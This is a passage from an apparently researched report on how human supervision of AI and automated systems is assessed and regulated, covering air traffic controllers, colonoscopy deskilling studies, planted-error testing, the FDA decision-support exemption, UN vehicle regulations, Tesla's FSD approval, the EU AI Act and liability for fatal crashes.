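| Authority to stop without penalty | Records of past stops and what happened to the people who made them | Stopping costs the supervisor pay, promotion or a missed target |
| Limits on workload | Staffing for the busiest hour, including simultaneous failures | The supervisor has other duties that can't wait |
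| Training on failures | Scores on realistic failures of the current software | Training covers only normal operation or an older version |

Supervision should fail the test if it fails any one requirement, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the six requirements holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold together only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so the miss rate is at least 26%.

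The fourth requirement is easy to satisfy on paper, since nearly every company will say that its staff may stop the system whenever they are worried. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report each time they override the AI may let a doubtful decision through if they can't easily explain their objection. But having to explain a decision can also make people more careful. A company could keep that benefit by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing with the AI is no longer a sure way to avoid paperwork.

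Conflicting duties can have the same effect as a penalty. Sterz and colleagues imagine a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the manager can correct it only by inviting people with lower scores, they will appear to be failing to invite the best candidates. A poorly designed job can also lead bored supervisors to overrule the AI unnecessarily so that they feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work motivating and satisfying, which may help well-intentioned supervisors stay that way but won't change those with bad intentions.

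*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, argues that oversight gives attackers a new target. They could falsify the information a supervisor relies on, block the override, threaten the supervisor, or bribe them to ignore problems. Each attack removes one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. An intruder who can reach the AI and the supervisor's screen through the same network can disable both at once, so the two are not independent. The assessor should ask who can alter the supervisor's display and controls, and whether the supervisor could tell if someone had.

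### Why a licence to do the job is not enough

A licensed air traffic controller has shown that they can keep aircraft apart. If software starts directing the traffic and the controller watches it, the licence still shows that the controller understands the task and could probably do it, but not that they know how this software fails, would notice a failure in time, or could take over a plan they didn't start.

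Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how British air traffic controllers come to trust the tools they already have. They observed two operations rooms and simulator training sessions, and spoke with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study was part of Project Bluebird, which aims to show that AI agents can manage aircraft with increasing competence.

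One of the current tools predicts when two aircraft may come too close together. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts the tool could show around a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another controller, who thought the tool was right about 90% of the time, had learned where to be careful: "I've been caught out here before."

Controllers trusted a tool in some situations and doubted it in others, and they kept adjusting that trust as they gained experience. They work in groups called watches, whose members share shifts and swap tips about shortcuts and weaknesses. Different watches use the same tools in different ways. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to rely on it.

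This is good evidence that supervising a tool is a separate skill, which even licensed professionals have to learn for each tool. It is weaker evidence that controllers would catch a dangerous failure, because the study recorded what they said and did but not how often they were right. The weaknesses they described were also mostly false alarms, which they meet every day. Experience with false alarms teaches people which warnings to ignore, but the most dangerous error for a supervisor is a conflict the software never shows. If that happens only once in ten years, the controllers on watch will have no tips for catching it.

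The controllers in the study were also still controlling traffic, with software to advise them. In the air traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, oversight is part of that work, because controllers exercise it each time they accept or reject a suggestion. Once the software gives the instructions itself, controllers no longer make those decisions, and they lose the daily practice through which they learned the software's weaknesses.

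A supervisor's qualification should therefore be specific to the system as well as the task. To earn it, a controller could work through recorded and simulated failures of that software, including missed conflicts and solutions that fix one conflict but create another. The qualification would lapse after a major update, because the new version may fail where the old one was reliable. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors helps people spot them later. General teaching about AI seems to help less, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

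### Whether supervisors lose the skill they need

A supervisor who starts out well qualified may not stay that way. Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648),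 a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger, so the percentages in the table are comparable only within each row.

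| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

There are several reasons to doubt that the Polish doctors lost skill. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be because chance had raised those earlier rates. Five of the 19 doctors did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the fall. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination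 as before.

The figure for examinations with AI, 25.3%, is also puzzling because it was lower than the doctors had achieved before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could replace, or something else about those months made adenomas harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they call for randomised trials to settle the question.

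The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both results could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the researchers from the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to supervisors, who always have AI. Regular practice without AI would also offer limited protection, since the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it.

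*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a third, longer study, in which 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

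So the evidence doesn't establish that supervisors will lose their skills, but a safety case can't assume they won't. Even a modest loss could matter. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them. If that rate fell by the same proportion as in Poland, it would drop to 63%, and the doctor would miss adenomas in 37% of these patients instead of 20%. An operator can check for skill loss by measuring how well supervisors perform without the AI, before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards.

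### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports test how well baggage screeners spot rare threats by using threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other banned item into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which threats are fake. After a correct detection, the system reveals that the item was a test. Many countries require airports to use this method. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

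The same paper describes experiments on whether planted targets also help people find real ones. It reports a benefit, and examines whether that benefit depends on the feedback and whether it extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. If it does extend to them, planted errors would improve supervision as well as measure it.

Airport results already show how detection changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study in which the detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then declined increasingly fast. The European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little was known about how performance changes over those 20 minutes, and that researchers had not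 confirmed the reliability and validity of the planted-image data.

These findings don't supply a detection rate that a hospital or taxi company could borrow, so each operator has to measure its own supervisors.

A hospital could test a radiologist's supervision of an AI by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into the radiologist's daily work, some of them with a wrong suggestion from the AI. The system would record whether the radiologist corrected the suggestion in time, then reveal the test before the result reached a patient's file. A software company could plant a flawed change and block it automatically if the reviewer approved it. Both should also count how often reviewers overrule correct suggestions, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

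Frequent staged failures keep supervisors more alert than they would otherwise be. Planting errors also avoids this problem if the operator never stops, because the higher frequency of errors becomes part of the job. Supervisors can't tell planted errors from real ones, so they have to treat both the same way. With one planted error per shift, 30 supervisors complete 300 trials in ten working days, whereas waiting for real failures could take hundreds of thousands of hours. If they miss 30 of the 300, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% upper limit of about 13%, so the operator can claim a risk reduction by a factor of about 7.5 for as long as the planting continues.

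Judging individuals takes more data. If each supervisor has to catch at least 17 of 20 planted errors a month, someone who catches 90% in the long run will fail about 13% of the time, and someone who catches 80% will pass about 41% of the time. If the operator waits for 200 errors and requires at least 170 catches, those figures drop to about 1% and 4%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends combining results over time, and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners have to find.

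The method works only if planted errors look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some images contain visible artefacts or show implausible scenes. A screener who learns to recognise these could score well and still miss a real bomb. Errors written by a hospital's test team could be similarly recognisable, so it is better to use mistakes the AI has actually made.

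Cars are harder to test this way because a planted driving error can injure someone before anyone corrects it, whereas a hospital can withdraw a false diagnosis. An operator could plant errors on a closed track or in a simulator, but the driver there knows that a test is likely. On the road, the operator could plant only mild errors, such as stopping slightly too far forward at an empty junction. Catching those shows that the driver is paying some attention, but not that they could stop a sudden swerve.

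Planted errors also share the main weakness of staged failures, which is that somebody has to think of them first. Operators can check how much this matters by later auditing a sample of ordinary decisions for real errors. If supervisors catch 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the safety case should use the 60% figure, and the missed errors should go into the next month's tests.

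## What the law accepts from a supervisor, and who answers when supervision fails

An operator that plants errors and audits real decisions can work out its supervisors' miss rate, but regulators rarely ask for that rate. American law exempts some medical software from review because a doctor can check its advice. The international rules for driver assistance require tests of the car but rely on the driver to make up for what the car can't do. The EU's AI Act requires both human oversight and separate measures to make the system accurate and reliable.

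### A doctor's review in place of the regulator's

Congress created the medical exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and FDA reissued on 29 January. Two law firms summarise the conditions, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. Software is not a medical device if it meets all four:

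1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not "rely primarily" on them.

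The first condition rules out AI that reads mammograms, brain scans or colonoscopy video. But a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis could qualify, and its developer could then sell it without showing FDA how often it is wrong.

The fourth condition is an argument from supervision, based on what the software allows a doctor to do and what the developer intends. The developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the basis for the advice, or that they catch errors when they do. There is reason to doubt this, since explanations made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and wrong answers with plausible sources often persuaded physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. A developer could therefore meet the condition by adding citations that make the software's errors more convincing.

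FDA limits the exemption for urgent decisions. Until 2026, it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the limit now falls under the fourth condition, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. According to the National Law Review, FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and one passage in the guidance still appears to apply the old rule, perhaps by oversight.

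The change makes little practical difference. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that, under the new guidance, FDA still regulates software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device. This resembles the nuclear convention of not counting on operators in the first half hour. But Covington notes that FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". Urgency is also only one reason a reviewer may run out of time. A pharmacist with 400 routine orders to check in a morning has too little time for each one.

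FDA's 2022 guidance also warned that people may rely too heavily on software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options. That is plausible, but Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list. One experiment doesn't settle which design is safer, but it shows why FDA would do better to ask developers to test how doctors behave than to infer it from the screen layout.

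The exemption is easiest to defend for software that works like a reference book, since FDA doesn't approve reference books either. If the software makes a recommendation about a particular patient, a hospital that wants a safety case has to collect the evidence itself, including how often the software is wrong and how many of those errors the hospital's doctors correct.

### UN Regulation 171: approval that assumes an attentive driver

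Regulators scrutinize cars more closely. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches. UNECE is the United Nations body through which governments agree on vehicle standards. The manufacturer must document the system's limits, let the authorities test it on tracks and public roads, and monitor it after sale. If the system can't detect that it has reached one of its limits, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this doesn't make it unsafe. The car also needs automatic emergency braking, which the driving software isn't allowed to switch off. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking before the crash in Tempe.

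Even so, the approval depends on a supervisor. The driver keeps full responsibility and must watch the road and the system at all times. UNECE accepts that software which changes lanes or turns may not always obey traffic rules, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this", which means that it counts as compensation for legal purposes whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

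UNECE also recognises the main weakness of this assumption, which is that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. Its remedy is to have the car monitor the driver. The table shows the latest times at which the car must respond if the driver looks away and doesn't look back:

| Seconds since looking away | What the car must have done | Distance at 30 mph | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
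| 5 | Asked the driver to look at the road | 67 m | 156 m |
| 8 | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 107 m | 250 m |
| 13 | Told the driver to take control immediately | 174 m | 407 m |
| 18 | Begun to bring itself to a stop | 241 m | 563 m |

In Tempe, the supervisor's last glance away from the road lasted about five seconds. Under these rules, the first request could have come about one second before impact, when she was looking up anyway. But on an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds, which would have made the car stop. A second such stop would have disabled the system until she restarted the car. So this kind of monitoring is better at removing a persistently inattentive driver than at preventing a crash when a driver looks away at the wrong moment.

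Drivers may find ways around attention monitoring. A glance at the road lasting a fifth of a second can count as attention, although manufacturers must have some way to handle repeated short glances elsewhere. UNECE acknowledges that the cameras can't directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. The car's actions must remain controllable given the driver's reaction time, but the general requirements don't set a maximum miss rate.

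Governments have since extended what the software may do, adopting new amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Cars may now start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. ETSC objects that the driver is still entirely responsible in law, while having less to do and more reason to stop paying attention.

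During the negotiations in January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to correct safety problems. This didn't answer the question, and the chair of the wider meeting then invited all countries to submit safety data.

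#### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla has tested the limits of this approach. Its "FSD (Supervised)", short for Full Self-Driving, can perform most of the driving task with the driver's hands off the wheel. The Netherlands approved it in 2026 under an exemption for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant for such an exemption must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require.

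The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half. It says that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It also considers the system safer than other driver assistance because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly, so the safety claim depends largely on supervision. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority collected its own data and also used data from recent Teslas without the system. Comparing cars with and without the system is useful if both groups drove on similar roads, but outsiders can't easily check this. Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed.

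The system, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving", still needs approval from the rest of the EU. Italy's support in November brought the total in favour to 12 of 27 member states, three short of the number required, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The states in favour must also represent enough of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backs approval, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Officials had expected to vote in October, but as of 1 December they might vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

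Tesla has made one change that directly helps the supervisor. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW has approved a reduction in how far the software can exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. In a 30 mph zone, that lowers the maximum from 45 to 33 mph. The lower speed cuts braking distance by almost half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and it gives the driver more time to notice a mistake.

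ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the EU authorises the exemption, the European Commission must propose matching changes to Regulation 171. A vote on one company's product could therefore set the rule for other manufacturers too, although the committee debates it in private.

#### American investigations

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator investigates afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining FSD in October 2024 because the system might fail to detect when glare or dust had impaired its cameras. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. The analysis now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million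 Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about whether the software alerts drivers early enough to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). The inquiry also concerns whether the driver is a check independent of the cameras, since glare can affect both at once.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into about 2.9 million vehicles, including some that drove through red lights. A US congressman has asked the agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos show that monitoring can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers the cars woke or stopped. RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

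### The EU AI Act: oversight as one duty among several

The EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets access to essential services. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

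- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

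The two articles cover much of what an assessor should ask about a supervisor, including whether that person has real authority to stop the system. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or requires a company to measure its supervisors' miss rate.

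The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This helps keep one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still mistake the same lookalike for the person sought.

The Act's advantage over the FDA exemption is that it requires oversight in addition to other safeguards, not in place of them. Other articles require the provider to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. An engineer would also put oversight last, since it is better to prevent a failure than to rely on someone to catch it.

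None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The original general deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a law published on 24 July, nine days beforehand, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
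| AI built into products covered by the listed EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

As first adopted, the Act puts medical devices in the second group. It mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, so Articles 14 and 26 won't directly govern a supervised taxi.

### Who answered for two fatal crashes

Laws about supervision also have to settle who is responsible when it fails. Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver, as does the private hire licence for London's supervised taxis. But under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the person in the driving seat of a car approved to drive itself will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company will answer for it instead. In civil cases, a court can often divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer.

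After the Tempe crash, criminal responsibility fell on the supervisor alone. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. In 2020 prosecutors charged the supervisor with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but the settlement produced no public ruling on the company's decisions to remove the second employee and switch off Volvo's emergency braking.

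The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

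The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million.

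Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a brief in which business groups object that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $170 million.

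The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and an appeal court may reverse it. But it shows that a manufacturer may be held liable even if it tells drivers they are responsible. If a company can foresee that drivers will stop watching, a jury may ask what the company did about it. Becker and colleagues reasoned similarly when they included an inattentive driver in their assessment of a lane-centring system.

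### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for how a person in the supervisor's position can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The blame falls on the nearest human, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

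One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the problem, reduced the emergency cooling, and received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that people explaining the pilots' mistakes gave too little weight to how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and task.

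These two well-known accidents show how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens. Awad and colleagues (2020) offer some experimental support in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. They asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When both had made an error, people tended to blame the machine less than the human.

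Sometimes the operator deserves the blame. The Tempe supervisor chose to stream a television show, and calling her a crumple zone doesn't change that. Elish's idea is more useful for asking whether blaming her ended the search for other causes. It didn't, since the NTSB also cited Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. *Benavides* shows that blame can reach the manufacturer too. But in both cases the driver's mistake was obvious from the start, while the company's part emerged only through an investigation or a lawsuit.

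### Can oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies on systems such as those that help officials make decisions about individuals. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask, such as recognising wrong advice and overruling it, and that requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed system look acceptable. A government can promise that a human makes the final decision, adopt software it could not otherwise justify, and blame the official who followed the software's advice when something goes wrong.

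One could reply that the first step is too sweeping, because people do correct errors under some conditions, which Sterz and colleagues set out. Baggage screeners, pilots and some doctors catch many of the failures they face. A government could therefore improve oversight instead of giving up on it. This is a good answer only for an agency that has tested its supervisors rather than merely appointed them.

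Defenders of oversight can also argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may want an official to hear their explanation and correct a mistake in their file, even if officials make slightly more errors than the software overall. That is a reason to keep an official involved, but the safety case can count the official as a safeguard only if there is evidence that they prevent harm.

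The most practical objection to removing an oversight rule is that nothing may replace it. An agency could then use the software with no human check at all. Green anticipates this and proposes that agencies provide a justification, similar to a safety case, before using a system. They would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification and approve or reject it.

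Green's objection applies most strongly to the FDA exemption, where a doctor's ability to review the advice removes the need for the developer to show that the software works. It applies less to Regulation 171 because authorities test the car, although they assume the driver will compensate for some of its weaknesses. It applies least to the AI Act, provided that regulators enforce the requirements for accuracy and risk management as seriously as those for oversight. If they accept a named supervisor and a training certificate as enough, the objection will apply there too.

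### What liability does to the miss rate

Holding supervisors liable is supposed to make them more careful. Suppose a supervisor expects to lose L, in fines or earnings, whenever a failure they miss causes harm. If watching more closely reduces the miss rate from m₁ to m₂, and the software fails dangerously f times per hour, each hour of extra attention saves the supervisor an average of

> f × (m₁ − m₂) × L

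Suppose a missed failure costs the supervisor £100,000, and extra attention would cut the chance of missing one from 50% to 20%. If the software fails once per 10,000 hours, the extra attention is worth £3 an hour to the supervisor. At one failure per million hours, it is worth 3p. The legal incentive to watch therefore weakens as the software improves, while the supervisor also loses the habit of expecting failures.

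Drivers don't make this calculation at the wheel, and a well-publicised prosecution might frighten them more than the odds justify. But fear can change only what supervisors choose to do, such as streaming television. It can't restore attention that has faded involuntarily or help them see a pedestrian hidden by glare.

Liability can also make supervision worse. A driver who fears blame for missing a hazard may brake needlessly, and a doctor may accept AI advice they would otherwise question because agreeing seems legally safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it, though they were judging written scenarios, not serving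 on a real jury.

Liability is more likely to improve safety if it falls on whoever can change the system. A company with 1,000 supervised cars, each on the road for 2,000 hours a year, would have 200 dangerous failures a year if its software failed once per 10,000 hours. If drivers missed 20% of those failures instead of 50%, there would be 60 fewer harms a year. At £500,000 per harm, that would save £30 million a year, or £30,000 per car. A company that had to pay the full cost would therefore have a financial reason to spend £20,000 per car on better monitoring and shorter shifts. It could also spend the money on making the software fail less often, which the driver cannot do.

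If the company pays only a third of the damages, as Tesla would without punitive damages, the same measures save it £10,000 per car, and it has no financial reason to adopt them. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but they are unpredictable, and many cases never reach a jury. ETSC reports that Tesla recently settled a lawsuit over a woman who died in 2023 after a car using FSD hit her. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation from software companies. Injured people will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

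Regulators could penalize poor supervision before a crash happens. They could fine an operator that doesn't watch its driver videos, or suspend its permit if its supervisors miss too many planted errors. These penalties would give the company a reason to supervise well every month, however rare crashes are.

Supervisors need to be able to report mistakes without ruining their careers. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but not if the violation was deliberate or criminal. A taxi company could protect a driver who reports taking over too late, while still dismissing one who watches television. Its engineers would then learn about failures that caused no harm, and could use them in the next round of tests.

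## Certifying the system itself

System certification is approval based on evidence about how an AI system behaves and how it was developed, without relying on a supervisor to catch its errors. A driverless taxi, for example, has nobody on board to take over or to report takeovers, so its maker has to show beforehand that the software rarely causes harm on its own.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

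On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in Geneva adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. They voted twice on the same technical requirements because the main car markets belong to two different treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, unanimously, for what became UN Regulation 185, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, backed Global Technical Regulation 26, the parallel text under a 1998 agreement.

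Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer that wins approval in one country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement does not provide for this mutual recognition of approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into its own law, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

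Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules apply to software that performs the whole driving task within stated operating conditions. They cover two types of feature, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software. One type relies on a "fallback user" to take over when the car signals, and the other needs no such user. If the fallback user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. A manufacturer may therefore design a car to request human help, but can't make the safety of the ride depend on a response.

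#### From the developer's office to the road

A company that wants approval for a driverless taxi in one town needs a safety management system, which is the set of roles, procedures and records it uses to find hazards, decide what to fix and control changes to the software. Auditors check this system, and it has to cover the taxi's whole life, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. A good system is evidence that the company works carefully, but not of how often the taxi would hit a cyclist.

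That evidence belongs in the safety case. The company has to support the safety case with test results for ordinary driving, emergencies, breakdowns of the taxi's own equipment, and the edges of its operating conditions, such as when snow starts to fall. The national approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185. The global technical regulation lets each country choose the reviewer, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

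The test results come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A simulator can produce thousands of cyclists at different speeds and in different light. Track tests check that the real taxi brakes as the simulated one did, and road tests reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. The company also has to show that its simulator is credible. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

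It is hard to say when a set of tests is complete. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of draft guidance from April suggests judging coverage by the surroundings, the driving skills, the type of scenario and the traffic rules, because none of these is enough alone. Even the list of things a car might hit is open to argument. When one delegate proposed counting animals as "other road users", some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

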